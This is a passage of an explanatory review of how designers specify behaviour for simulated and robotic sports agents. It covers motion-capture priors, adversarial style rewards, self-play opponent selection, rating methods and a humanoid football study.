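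Four separate penalties would conflict, because no movement closely resembles both following a target and shooting. Liu and colleagues instead combined the priors into a mixture, w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + w₃μ₃ + w₄μ₄, with weights that add up to 1, and penalised the distance from that. None of the four terms can be negative, so the mixture is at least as large as any one of them. For any prior *i*, this gives

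log [p / mixture] ≤ log [p / (wᵢμᵢ)] = log [p / μᵢ] + log (1/wᵢ)

Averaging over the intentions the player chooses gives

D(p ‖ mixture) ≤ D(p ‖ μᵢ) + log (1/wᵢ)

The penalty against the mixture is therefore at most the penalty against any single prior plus log(1/w), where w is that prior's weight in the mixture. With a weight of 0.25, this adds log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Suppose a player behaves exactly like the shooting prior and is 40 nats away from each of the other three. The average of the four separate penalties would be 30 nats, but the penalty against the mixture is at most 1.39 nats.

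The player can therefore switch between dribbling and shooting with little penalty, and nobody has to write a rule for when to switch. This is harder with a weighted sum of rewards, because a bonus for dribbling still applies when the player should shoot. Lowering a prior's weight increases the penalty for using its skill without forbidding it. At a weight of 0.01, the extra penalty is at most 4.6 nats.

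The training objective is the shaped reward minus λ times this penalty. Population-based training sets λ, the mixture weights and the reward weights. Players trained without the drill priors did much worse.

### Scoring how human a movement looks

Peng, Ma and colleagues took a different approach in *AMP* (2021), short for adversarial motion priors. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded movement from the agent's own. The agent earns a style reward when the discriminator takes its movement for recorded movement. Both networks keep learning, so the agent has to match the recordings more closely as the discriminator improves. The documentation of Rofunc, a robotics software library, gives the total reward as

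r = w_G r_G + w_S r_S

where r_G is the reward for the task and r_S is the style reward. The style reward depends only on two successive states of the body. It needs no joint commands, so the designers can skip the thousands of tracking policies, and they don't have to choose which clip the agent should follow at each moment.

Escontrela and colleagues learned a style reward from only a few seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd and used it to train a controller for a real four-legged robot. The robot moved efficiently and changed gait naturally without a complex hand-written reward.

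An adversarial prior still has the drawback of a weighted sum, since somebody must decide how much weight to give style relative to the task. The agent also starts out with random joint commands, whereas a latent prior built from a frozen decoder limits the available movements before the task begins, which improves the first random attempts. The adversarial prior's discriminator rewards matching the overall mix of recorded movements. Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025) note that this captures a general style but doesn't reproduce a particular motion as closely as many animators need.

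### Tennis and football on real robots

Two projects from 2026 compared these approaches on sports tasks and then ran their policies on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught the robot to return a tennis ball. They recorded five amateurs performing separate strokes and steps in a three-by-five-metre area, because recording real matches precisely would have required cameras around a whole court. The resulting five hours of movement data had no annotations and no information about how to combine the strokes and steps.

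The recordings were least reliable at the wrist, where small errors matter most, and fitting them to a robot's body made the errors worse. The researchers therefore left the racket wrist out of the movement controller. They randomly disturbed the wrist while training the controller, so that it learned to keep the rest of the body stable however the wrist moved. The high-level policy then controlled the wrist directly and the other joints through latent actions, which play the same role as motor intentions.

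They also limited how far the policy could stray from recorded movement. A prior network gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the latent action, based on the current state of the body. The policy's output *u* then sets

z = μ + λσ tanh(u)

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so each component of *z* stays within λ standard deviations of its mean. The policy can therefore vary *z* more where human movement varies more.

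In simulation, a return counted as a success if it landed within 2.5 metres of the target. Reinforcement learning without recordings failed to learn the task. The other results, averaged over 10,000 trials, were:

| Method | Forehand success | Backhand success | Average torque, forehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prior | 41% | 37% | 13.8 |
| Earlier latent prior | 72% | 63% | 9.8 |
| Full method | 97% | 82% | 7.4 |
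| Without wrist correction | 82% | 69% | 8.9 |
| Without the limit on latent actions | 93% | 77% | 12.5 |

Removing the limit lowered the success rate by only a few points, but the joints worked about 70 per cent harder on forehands and the movement became jittery. A designer who looked only at success rates would miss most of the limit's effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the real robot in 20 rallies with human players, an easier test than the one in simulation. The robot returned 91 per cent of forehands and 78 per cent of backhands into the court. These percentages are consistent with 10 of 11 forehands and 7 of 9 backhands, so one or two different outcomes would change them noticeably. The recordings did not replace reward design, as the high-level policy was still trained with 25 reward terms, including a penalty for breaking the intended stroke style.

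In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one football policy, SoccerBot, to move, dribble, trap and kick. They fitted recordings of human footballers to the robot's body and discarded the parts that its motors couldn't reproduce, which left about two and a half hours. As in the tennis project, a prior network outputs a latent action based on the state of the body, and the policy adds a correction.

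The researchers tested each method in 2,500 simulated episodes per skill. They also measured how far its movement was from two sets of human recordings, one used in training and one that no method had trained on.

| Method | Kick | Dribble | Trap | Distance from training recordings | Distance from new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 94% | 0% | 95% | 0.328 | 0.575 |
| Adversarial prior | 87% | 46% | 23% | 0.170 | 0.308 |
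| Tennis method | 91% | 85% | 86% | 0.231 | 0.603 |
| SoccerBot | 97% | 90% | 83% | 0.226 | 0.554 |
| SoccerBot without prior network | 94% | 89% | 94% | 0.234 | 0.582 |

The latent methods made dribbling possible, while the task reward alone never did. The adversarial prior produced the most humanlike movement by a clear margin but usually failed to trap the ball. These results support the view that adversarial training has trouble balancing style against the task. But both comparisons come from teams proposing latent methods, and an adversarial prior's performance depends heavily on careful tuning of its weights.

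The evidence that latent priors make movement more human is mixed. Every method with a latent prior produced movement closer to the training recordings than the policy trained only on the task reward, without human data. SoccerBot's movement was only slightly closer to the new recordings than that policy's, and the tennis method's was further away.

The prior network also seems to make SoccerBot worse at trapping and kicking moving balls. Without it, SoccerBot trapped 94 per cent of passes instead of 83, and succeeded in 92 per cent of kicks at a ball rolling towards it instead of 73. Shao and colleagues observed that the full version often blocked fast passes with an outstretched leg, so the ball bounced away. The full version also started some training episodes where another skill had ended. Removing this part of the training while keeping the prior network improved trapping even more,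 so the prior network can't be the whole explanation for the poor trapping.

Shao and colleagues then gave the real robot 20 trials of each skill. The average error in kick direction rose from 4 degrees in simulation to 10, and the error in kick speed rose from 8 to 47 per cent. They suspect this is because the simulated ball is rigid, while a real ball deforms when the robot kicks it.

SoccerBot relies on an outside command to choose when to dribble or kick and in which direction. *PhysicsFC* (Kim, Jung and Lee, 2025) similarly separates skills from the choice between them for simulated footballers. Each skill has its own policy built on a shared latent prior, and hand-written rules switch between the policies according to the user's commands and the situation. Both systems use recordings as a source of human movement but not of tactics.

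### Can strategy be recorded too?

Recordings of strategy are most useful when they include the players' commands. Video games can log every command, so a program can learn from human games without having to infer which commands produced the play. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes how DeepMind used such logs to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a game in which each player builds an economy and an army. AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games, and this training alone made it better than about 84 per cent of ranked human players.

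AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning against a league of opponents, while a KL penalty kept its policy near the one it had learned from human games. In some training games, it also earned extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a particular human player. This kept it practising a range of human openings when it might otherwise have settled on a few. The final versions ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players, so the human prior did not limit AlphaStar to the level of the people it had copied.

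Football has no comparable store of human commands. TiKick, a 2021 system for the simulator Google Research Football, learned from recorded games played by another program, WeKick, which controlled one player at a time (Wakabayashi, Yamazaki and Ohara, *Construction of Football Agents by Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Relative Positional Information*, 2025). TiKick gave more weight to recorded actions that had earned higher rewards, and it had the highest win rate of the agents its designers compared in 11-a-side games. A team can therefore learn a good deal from recorded play, but in this case someone first had to train a strong agent to produce the recordings.

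Wakabayashi and colleagues used player and ball positions from 95 games in Japan's J1 League to learn a reward for positioning. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. They described each player's situation by features such as the distance to the goal and the share of defenders nearby, and calculated the average features of real players. They then searched for feature weights that would lead an agent trained on the weighted sum to produce similar averages. The agent's total reward also included rewards for events such as goals and shots.

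The positional reward was tested in Google Research Football with four attackers against eight rule-based defenders. The test compared how often agents and real players occupied each square of a grid covering half the pitch. The KL divergence between the two was 0.060 with the positional reward and 0.158 without it. The agents' mix of actions was also closer to the players' with the reward, with a divergence of 0.262 instead of 0.406.

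The new agent matched human shooting distance less closely than the ordinary agent did. On a pitch two units long, real players shot from an average of 0.245 units from the goal, the ordinary agent from 0.255 and the new agent from 0.221. The learned reward also slightly favoured having defenders between the ball and two of the players waiting for a pass, the opposite of what a receiver should want. The experiment is decent evidence that match data can help specify where players should stand. However, it measured resemblance to human play rather than how often the team won, so it leaves open whether those positions help this team win.

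### Where recordings mislead

A prior is least reliable for behaviour that is rare in its data. When Merel and colleagues tested their controller on new clips, it failed at some jumps and at walking backwards. To find out why, they took the clips on which it scored less than half as well as the tracking policies and searched directly for better motor intentions. This raised the median score from 43 to 78 per cent of the tracking policies' score, so the decoder could perform much of the movement, but the encoder had produced the wrong intentions.

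Designers can anticipate some gaps in the recordings. Liu and colleagues' 1,245 football snippets included about 100 of people diving, sliding or getting up from the ground, partly so that players could recover from falls. A larger gap is that the recordings leave out the ball. A recording may show a perfect kicking movement without showing where the foot should meet the ball, so the agent still has to learn this from rewards.

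Differences between the recorded person's body and the simulated one cause further errors. Liu and colleagues first resized their simulated body to match each person they had recorded, then worked out the joint angles and transferred these to the standard body. This handles differences in proportions, but the same angles can have different effects on a body with different masses and strength limits. Training a policy to track each clip corrects some of these errors. Discarding movements that a robot can't follow, as the SoccerBot team did, avoids impossible targets but may also remove the most athletic examples.

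A prior can also hold an agent back when people's habits are not the best way to play. For a single decision, the policy that best balances the expected reward Q against λ times the KL penalty is

p(a) ∝ μ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose human players choose a familiar move 99 per cent of the time and an unusual one 1 per cent of the time. The familiar move wins 50 per cent of games, and the unusual one wins 60 per cent. With λ = 0.1, the best policy under the penalty chooses the unusual move about 3 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, that rises to more than 99 per cent. If people never made the move and the prior gave it zero probability, the best policy would never choose it at any positive λ.

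Human habits fell short in the game of Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) compared a network trained on expert human games with one trained only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second was beating it within a day of training. Go has simple moves and exact rules, so a learner can start from random play without first having to learn to balance. In humanoid football, the outer loop can lower λ if the drill priors are reducing the team's wins, but it can't change the frozen movement controller, so the players remain limited to movements the decoder can produce.

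## Learning strategy by self-play

The Go network that overtook its human-trained rival learned by self-play, which means training a policy against copies, past versions or relatives of itself. A basic version repeats four steps:

1. Choose an opponent from a pool of stored policies.
2. Play many matches against it.
3. Update the learner's policy by reinforcement learning, so that it wins more often.
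4. Store a copy of the learner in the pool.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, fit many self-play methods into a loop like this, whose rule for choosing opponents can change after each round. The opponent's policy usually stays fixed during a match, so the learner faces an ordinary decision problem, which changes whenever the opponent's policy does.

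The designer only has to state who wins, and the opponents set the standard of play. If q(j) is the share of matches against opponent *j*, the learner maximises

q(1) × P(beat opponent 1) + q(2) × P(beat opponent 2) + …

The designer no longer has to specify how to defend well, but does have to choose q, which determines the opponents a team meets in training. A team that only meets opponents that defend near their own goal has no reason to learn how to play against those that press high up the pitch.

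Self-play also makes progress harder to measure. In a symmetric game, a policy playing a copy of itself wins as often as it loses, however well it plays. Researchers therefore save versions of the policy during training and test later ones against earlier ones.

### A curriculum that rises with the learner

A beginner that plays an expert loses almost every match whatever it tries, so it learns little from the results about which actions were better. Each result carries one bit of information if the learner wins half its matches, but only about 0.08 bits if it wins 1 per cent. Self-play creates what is called an automatic curriculum, in which the opponent improves along with the learner, so matches stay close while the standard rises.

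*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of self-play with simulated bodies, using a humanoid with 17 motorised joints and a four-legged "ant" with eight. The bodies competed one against one at sumo wrestling, penalty kicks, racing to a goal and blocking a runner's path. A win earned a reward of +1,000 and a loss −1,000.

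The agents learned several behaviours that had no reward term of their own. The humanoid wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. Kickers moved quickly left and right to fool the goalkeeper, and runners learned to duck under a blocker's raised arm.

The curriculum has trouble getting started, though. Two humanoids that can't stand up will never score a penalty, so both get the same result whatever they do. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a dense reward for basics such as standing and moving forward, then phased it out. At time *t* the reward was

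rₜ = αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R, with the R term present only at the last step

Here sₜ is the dense reward, R is the result, and αₜ fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training.

To test whether the dense reward had produced the skills, the researchers trained other agents that received both it and the reward for winning throughout training. These agents lost clearly to the ones whose dense reward had faded. The wrestlers trained this way only stood and moved towards the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. This is good evidence that competition produced most of the skill, once the dense reward had made competition possible.

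Even here, the reward depended on more than who won. In sumo, both wrestlers received a reward of −1,000 for a draw, so the game was not strictly zero-sum. A successful goalkeeper received an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because the researchers found that these bonuses made the defending look more realistic.

### Why the latest copy is not enough

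The simplest opponent for a learner is its own latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first policy always plays rock and each new policy is the best response to the previous one, the second always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new policy beats the one before it, but the fourth is identical to the first, so training can continue forever without producing a policy that is hard to beat.

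Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Real games can have such cycles too. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from results between the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using its value network and the other its policy network. The value version beat the policy version in 70 per cent of games, the policy version beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the value version in 60 per cent.

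Bansal and colleagues tested how the choice of opponents affected their wrestlers. They trained four policies for each body, drawing opponents from different parts of the learner's history, and then played the policies against one another. Some of the matches were draws.

| Opponents in training | Humanoid won | Humanoid lost | Ant won | Ant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
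| Most recent fifth | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against the latest version of the opponent gave the fewest wins for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best alternative differed between them. The researchers suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over on its own, so it is useless as an opponent, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still a challenge.

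The table doesn't prove that the weaker policies were cycling through the same strategies. The researchers also saw a different problem when two separate policies trained only against each other's latest version, in which one got ahead early and the other never recovered.

### Better ways to choose opponents

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the learner finds the best response at each round to the average of all the opponents' past strategies. If the history in rock-paper-scissors is one rock and one paper, paper earns an average of 0.5, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the learner plays paper again. After one rock and two papers, scissors does as well as paper. The individual choices still cycle, but the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history approach one third each, which is the equilibrium.

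The useful result is therefore the average of all the policies, not the latest policy. Fictitious self-play extends this idea to games with a sequence of moves. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural version in which deep reinforcement learning approximates the best responses and a second network learns to imitate the average policy.

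Most large projects use a cruder way of choosing opponents. OpenAI Five, for example, played against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest. This keeps most matches close while penalising the learner for forgetting how to beat older strategies.

Another remedy is to train more often against the opponents the learner is least likely to beat. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program, did this with prioritised fictitious self-play. In one common version, the probability of choosing opponent *j* is proportional to (1 − pⱼ)², where pⱼ is the learner's chance of beating it. If the learner beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it plays them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of matches. However, an opponent the learner never beats gets the highest weight, even though those matches provide little information.

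All of these opponents descend from one learner, so they may share its weaknesses. A league trains several learners at once and uses them as one another's opponents. The 30 Capture the Flag agents that tuned their own reward weights also trained this way. AlphaStar's league also included exploiters, which trained to find weaknesses in the main agents.

Bansal and colleagues tried training wrestlers in a pool of three, each starting from different random settings. For humanoids, the best of the pool did much better than the best of three trained separately, but the pool made little difference for ants. The researchers suspect that separately trained ants behaved too much alike for the pool to add variety.

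*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles. It treats whole policies as the moves of a larger game, the meta-game:

1. Start with one random policy.
2. Play the stored policies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to decide how often each stored policy should appear as an opponent, for example by calculating a Nash equilibrium.
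4. Train a new policy to do as well as possible against that mixture, add it to the set and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best response is paper, which is added to the set. The equilibrium between rock and paper is always to play paper, so scissors is added next. With all three in the set, the equilibrium plays each equally often, and the process stops because no new policy can beat that mixture on average. Putting all the weight on the latest policy would produce the endless cycle described above.

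Real games are harder because reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses and because the payoff table grows quickly. With *k* policies for each of *n* players, there are kⁿ combinations to evaluate.

### Measuring strength when there is no single best

Elo ratings assume that one number per player is enough. The predicted chance that player *i* beats player *j* is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

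Rock, paper and scissors all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even match between any two of them, though one always beats the other. In the Go example, Elo gave the policy version a 59 per cent chance of beating the value version, but it won only 30 per cent of the time. The policy version's overwhelming record against Zen had raised its rating.

Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that an agent can gain rating points if someone enters extra copies of an opponent it beats. Their alternative, Nash averaging, starts with a table A of log-odds, where Aᵢⱼ is the natural logarithm of the odds that agent *i* beats agent *j*. This value is 0 for an even match and about 4.6 for a 99 per cent chance of winning. Two imaginary selectors each choose a mixture of agents, and each tries to get the better average log-odds. The equilibrium mixture p* is one that no other mixture beats on average.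 If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the most evenly spread one. An agent's score is its average log-odds against p*, which is its entry in A·p*.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 99 per cent probability, which is a log-odds of 4.6. All three agents have an ordinary average log-odds of 0. If C is entered twice, A's average becomes (0 + 4.6 − 4.6 − 4.6)/4 = −1.15 and B's becomes +1.15, though no agent has changed. Nash averaging splits C's third of the mixture between its two copies, so every score stays at 0.

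A similar calculation for the three Go programs gives a mixture of 5/8 value version, 1/4 Zen and 1/8 policy version. It uses win rates instead of log-odds because a 100 per cent win rate has infinite log-odds. The policy version, which Elo ranked highest, has the smallest share of this unbeatable mixture.

Balduzzi and colleagues note that the mixture used in Nash averaging can change abruptly after a slight change in results, and that it depends on the choice of agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that scores may depend on only a few tasks, however much data is available. Because Nash averaging ignores copies, the designer also has no way to give an important task more weight.

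Another measure is exploitability, which *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) defines as the largest advantage an opponent can obtain against a policy. In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, an even mix of rock and paper has 0.5, and an equal mix of all three has 0. Nobody can calculate exploitability for football, but researchers can train a new opponent against a frozen policy. If that opponent fails to win, a better one might still succeed.

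### Eleven-a-side football without demonstrations

Google Research Football (Kurach, Raichuk et al., 2019) simulates a full match with offside, fouls and cards. A match lasts five minutes, or 3,000 steps. Players choose actions such as running in one of eight directions, passing, shooting or sliding. The simulator handles the body movements, so players still have to learn tactics but not how to control joints.

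The simulator's basic reward is +1 for a goal and −1 for conceding. An optional shaped reward divides the area in front of the opponents' goal into ten regions and gives 0.1 the first time in a match that the team has the ball in each, so passing back and forth earns no extra reward. In the first tests, agents controlled one player at a time while a rule-based program moved the others. Kurach and colleagues found that agents needed both the shaped reward and 500 million training steps to outscore the hardest built-in opponent. The researchers also had to remove an action for switching players, because agents used it to hand control back to the rule-based program.

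TiKick learned to control all ten outfield players from another program's recorded games. TiZero (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) learned to control all ten without any demonstrations. Its ten players share one policy network, which takes the player's number as an input, and a simple script controls the goalkeeper.

Training began with ten scenarios of rising difficulty. In the easiest, the team started close to the opponents' goal and faced slow players with poor stamina, so it sometimes scored even when it played clumsily. Later scenarios moved the team and the ball further back and made the opponents stronger. The opposing policy was a copy of the learner from the previous level. The team moved up a level when it won often enough.

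After the last scenario, training alternated between two phases. In the challenge phase, the team played its latest saved version 80 per cent of the time and older versions the rest, until it won 80 per cent of its matches against the latest one. In the generalise phase, it played opponents from the whole stored pool, chosen by the (1 − p)² rule, which favoured the hardest ones. When its average win rate against the pool passed 80 per cent, the system saved a new version and returned to the challenge phase.

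Training took 45 days on 800 processors and two graphics chips. The results per match were:

| Team | Won | Drawn | Lost | Goals | Completed passes | Assists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiZero | 85% | 9% | 7% | 3.4 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| TiKick | 54% | 22% | 24% | 1.8 | 7.0 | 0.6 |
| WeKick | 27% | 29% | 44% | 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| Hardest built-in opponent | 16% | 25% | 60% | 0.5 | 11.5 | 0.2 |

The team also learned recognisable tactics. Its defenders moved up in a line to catch attackers offside, and one forward stayed upfield, ready for a long pass, while the others defended.

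Lin and colleagues cite the passes and assists as evidence of teamwork, but they had rewarded passing directly. Each successful pass before a goal earned 0.05, a twentieth of the reward for scoring. They also gave small rewards for having the ball and penalties for crowding together or leaving the pitch. The high win rate is more convincing. The researchers calculated TiZero's skill rating from a pool that included its own earlier versions, which can distort ratings as extra copies do, but TiZero also came first on a public leaderboard, with a 96 per cent win rate.

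It is less clear which parts of the training mattered. The researchers compared their two-phase scheme with simpler ones only on noughts and crosses and a small version of Connect Four. The two-phase scheme learned faster and ended up stronger, but those games have no teammates and their rewards are less sparse than football's.

Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2026) wanted a version that game developers could train in about a week. In *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games*, they simplified the network, removing its memory, and added an exploration bonus called random network distillation. One network has fixed random settings, and a second learns to predict its output for each situation the team meets. The bonus is the squared prediction error, which shrinks as situations become familiar, so the team earns more for reaching unfamiliar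 ones.

The simplified system was trained five times with the bonus and five times without it. The bonus reduced the average time per curriculum scenario by 5 per cent and per challenge phase by 22 per cent, for a reported average gain of 13.3 per cent. But the runs with the bonus completed fewer challenge phases, 0.5 on average against 1.0. If the average time covers only completed phases, as it appears to, excluding the slower runs would make it look better. In the bonus's favour, some runs with it passed a generalise phase, which no run without it did.

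They also report that 18 per cent of shots scored with the bonus, compared with 5 per cent without it. However, the team with the bonus took only about one shot every nine matches, while the other took two every three. Multiplying accuracy by shot rate suggests that the team with the bonus scored slightly fewer goals. Neither team attacked effectively after a week of training, so the study gives some evidence of faster early learning but doesn't show how to match TiZero in less time.

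### Badminton, boxing and a robot footballer

In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents to play badminton with the result of each rally as the only reward. When receiving, an agent chooses one of up to 20 points at which to intercept the shuttle. After reaching that point, it chooses the direction, height and speed of its shot and which of 25 places on the court to move to next. A built-in controller handles the running.

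Training favoured recent opponents for the first three million steps. When progress levelled off, Ding compared continuing in the same way with switching to a broader mix, in which 70 per cent of opponents came from across the learner's history, 20 per cent were recent or newest versions, and 10 per cent followed simple rules. Across five pairs of runs, learners trained on the broader mix kept improving until about five or six million steps. This is a more direct test than most of whether variety helps, because both continuations started from the same policies.

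Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but not always. A version could do well against recent opponents and still have trouble with an older style. Each pairing had only 200 rallies, giving a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so narrow wins by earlier versions may be due to chance.

Ding also tested whether the players had learned where to move after a shot. When they kept their learned shots but always returned to the centre, their average Elo rating fell from 1,683 to 1,429. By the Elo formula, a player that chose its own position would win about 81 per cent of rallies against one that didn't. The learned positions depended on the shot. For example, a player moved forward after a short shot to cover the reply. The reward had no term for this behaviour, though training included an extra calculation that compared the chosen position with the alternatives to help with credit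 assignment.

The simulated players still played differently from professionals. Compared with the players in 4,055 human rallies, they played shorter rallies, moved closer to the net after shots, and aimed more often at the sidelines. Ding thinks this is partly because simulated players don't tire or mishit. Self-play finds strategies that win under the simulator's rules, so differences between the simulator and the real sport lead to differences in strategy.

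Rho and colleagues used self-play to discover a small set of movements that people could then use. A high-level policy chose one of five or six numbered skills every ten steps, and a low-level policy learned the movements for each skill. Both earned reward for winning at games such as ant sumo, robot-arm air hockey and humanoid boxing. The low-level policy also earned log q(*z* | *s*), where q(*z* | *s*) is another network's estimate of the probability that the agent is using skill *z*, given its body's state *s*. This reward is higher when the skills are easy to tell apart.

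The extra reward alone could favour trivial differences, such as slightly different ways of standing. The need to win made useful differences more likely, and the boxers learned separate skills for walking, punching and guarding. Four people each played five sumo games against the final ant and together won two of the 20.

The researchers then replaced the high-level policy with a person pressing buttons. Without further training, five people, including two authors, used the skills to steer through mazes and push a cube, succeeding at least 84 per cent of the time on every task. The skills came from a game rule rather than recordings, but they cover only what the game requires, so boxing won't teach a robot to handle small objects.

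In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI applied self-play to humanoid football. According to the company's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy's only objective was to score, and it trained against recent versions of itself. It could barely walk after a few simulated months, but later learned to get up after falling, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 simulated years, the company transferred it to a real robot, which played a match.

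Of these projects, this one comes closest to specifying only the goal of the sport, but the evidence is limited. Skild AI doesn't report win rates, match scores or the computing power used. It doesn't give the full reward function either, so readers can't tell whether terms for balance or energy use helped the policy learn to walk. The company presents self-play as a way to improve a model already trained on human data, but reports no experiment that separates the effect of that earlier training. It also doesn't compare recent opponents with a broader pool, the choice that mattered in badminton.

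### What competition leaves undetermined

Even a perfect learner could win in several ways. Bansal and colleagues found that training runs with the same rules often produced different behaviour. The reward for winning is the same for every winning style, so a designer who cares about style has to specify it some other way.

Teammates can also settle on different conventions in different training runs, such as who goes to the ball and who covers the space behind. In one run, player 1 learns to go and player 2 to cover, while in another they learn the reverse. Either arrangement works, but if player 1 from the first run joins player 2 from the second, both go to the ball every time. Match results can't reveal this problem as long as each team plays only with its own members.

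*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif et al., 2026) discusses a very simple convention, a shared rule for choosing between equally good actions. This rule can coordinate agents that all use it, but the paper cites an earlier warning that such a device "will only work in self-play". One of the paper's coordination tests replaces an agent's partner with one from another training run and measures how much longer the pair takes to catch its prey. A football version would exchange players between separately trained teams. The test matters most for robots that will have human teammates, who didn't take part in the training and don't know its conventions.

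A further problem arises when the game is not zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same expected result, so it doesn't matter much which one training reaches. This is not guaranteed in other games. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma in Zhang and colleagues' survey of self-play, two prisoners who both stay silent serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven years each. If only one confesses, that prisoner serves one year and the other serves eight. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess and serve seven years.

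Rough play in football can have the same structure. Suppose a win is worth 1, two teams that play in the same style each win half their matches, and a rough team beats a fair one in 70 per cent of matches. A team facing a rough opponent also loses 0.1 through injuries. Two fair teams then expect 0.5 each, and two rough teams expect 0.4 each. But a team does better by playing rough against either kind of opponent, expecting 0.7 instead of 0.5 against a fair team and 0.4 instead of 0.2 against a rough one. Self-play would therefore tend to make both teams rough, even though both would do better if they played fair.

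## The simulated humanoid football study

A footballer with 56 joints needs more information than shaped rewards, recordings or self-play can supply alone. Match results come too rarely to teach it to stand up, and the available recordings show how people move but leave out the ball. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their two-against-two teams in stages, with a different source of information for each level of play:

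| Level | Source of information | What the players learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | An hour and three quarters of motion capture | How to move like a human footballer |
| Ball skills | Four solo drills, each with its own rewards | How to chase, dribble, shoot and kick to a target |
| Team play | Matches against other learning players | When to use those skills, and where to go without the ball |

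Liu and colleagues call their approach an "effective solution to the important challenge of behaviour specification". They published the final version in *Science Robotics* in August 2022.

The motion capture came from a studio that had recorded it for other clients. The scenes showed several footballers at once, but the researchers treated each person's movement separately and ignored the interactions. The simulated players could therefore learn how to run and turn from the resulting 560 recordings, but not when to pass.

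### Four drills

A drill is much easier to specify than a match because it involves one player and one short task. In the first drill, the player follows a moving target and can see where it will go next. The dribbling drill is similar, but the player has to keep the ball near the target. In the shooting drill, the player has three touches to score. In the kicking drill, the player has two to six seconds to manoeuvre the ball and kick it to a distant target.

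The reward for following is e^(−d/2), where *d* is the player's distance from the target. It is 1 at the target, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.08 at a distance of 5, so the player earns more with each small step closer. For dribbling, *d* is the distance between the ball and the target. The reward for kicking to a target is e^(−d/5), which falls more slowly and is 0.37 at a distance of 5, so even a poor kick earns something. The three drills with a ball also reward the player for running towards the ball and for sending it towards the target or goal.

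For each drill, the researchers trained a population of players and made that drill's prior from the best player. Because the priors don't take the drills' targets as input, the players still had to learn from matches when to kick and in which direction.

### Training in matches

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment three times. Each run trained a new population of 16 players with its own drill priors, but all three used the same movement controller, built from the recordings. Training lasted 80 billion steps, which took about six weeks on a system with 4,096 worker programs simulating matches. At 30 milliseconds per step, that is about 76 years of football.

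For each match, the system drew two players at random from the population and made two copies of each, so each player's teammate was a copy of itself. The copies received no roles or player numbers and could not send each other messages. They could still behave differently because each saw the match from its own position.

A player earned +1 when its team scored and −1 when it conceded. It could also earn rewards for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal and, if it was nearer the ball than its teammate, for running towards the ball. This builds some division of labour into the reward, because the other player gains nothing by running towards the ball unless it can get closer than its teammate. The outer loop of population-based training evaluated players only by match results.

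The players in the team's videos trained in two rounds of 40 billion steps. In the second round, the researchers penalised players for deviating from the drill priors and from the behaviour of the best first-round player.

To measure progress, the researchers kept 13 opponents out of training, ranging from one that acted at random to several that played reasonably well. At regular intervals, each learning player faced them in 64 matches, and the researchers reported Elo ratings for the best three players in each population. After about two weeks, the best player decisively beat all 13, and it was still improving slowly at the end of training. This is good evidence of progress, but the researchers had trained the opponents themselves, so the ratings don't compare the players with an outside standard. The ratings also cover only the best players, so they don't show how well typical ones played.

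### From chasing the ball to sharing the work

During the first 24 hours, or about 1.5 billion steps, the players learned to move and to reach the ball. After six hours they could get up from 80 per cent of their falls. Teammates also got in each other's way because both usually ran to the ball.

Liu and colleagues measured this crowding with a score for division of labour:

1 − (share of time both teammates are within 2 metres of the ball) / (share of time at least one is)

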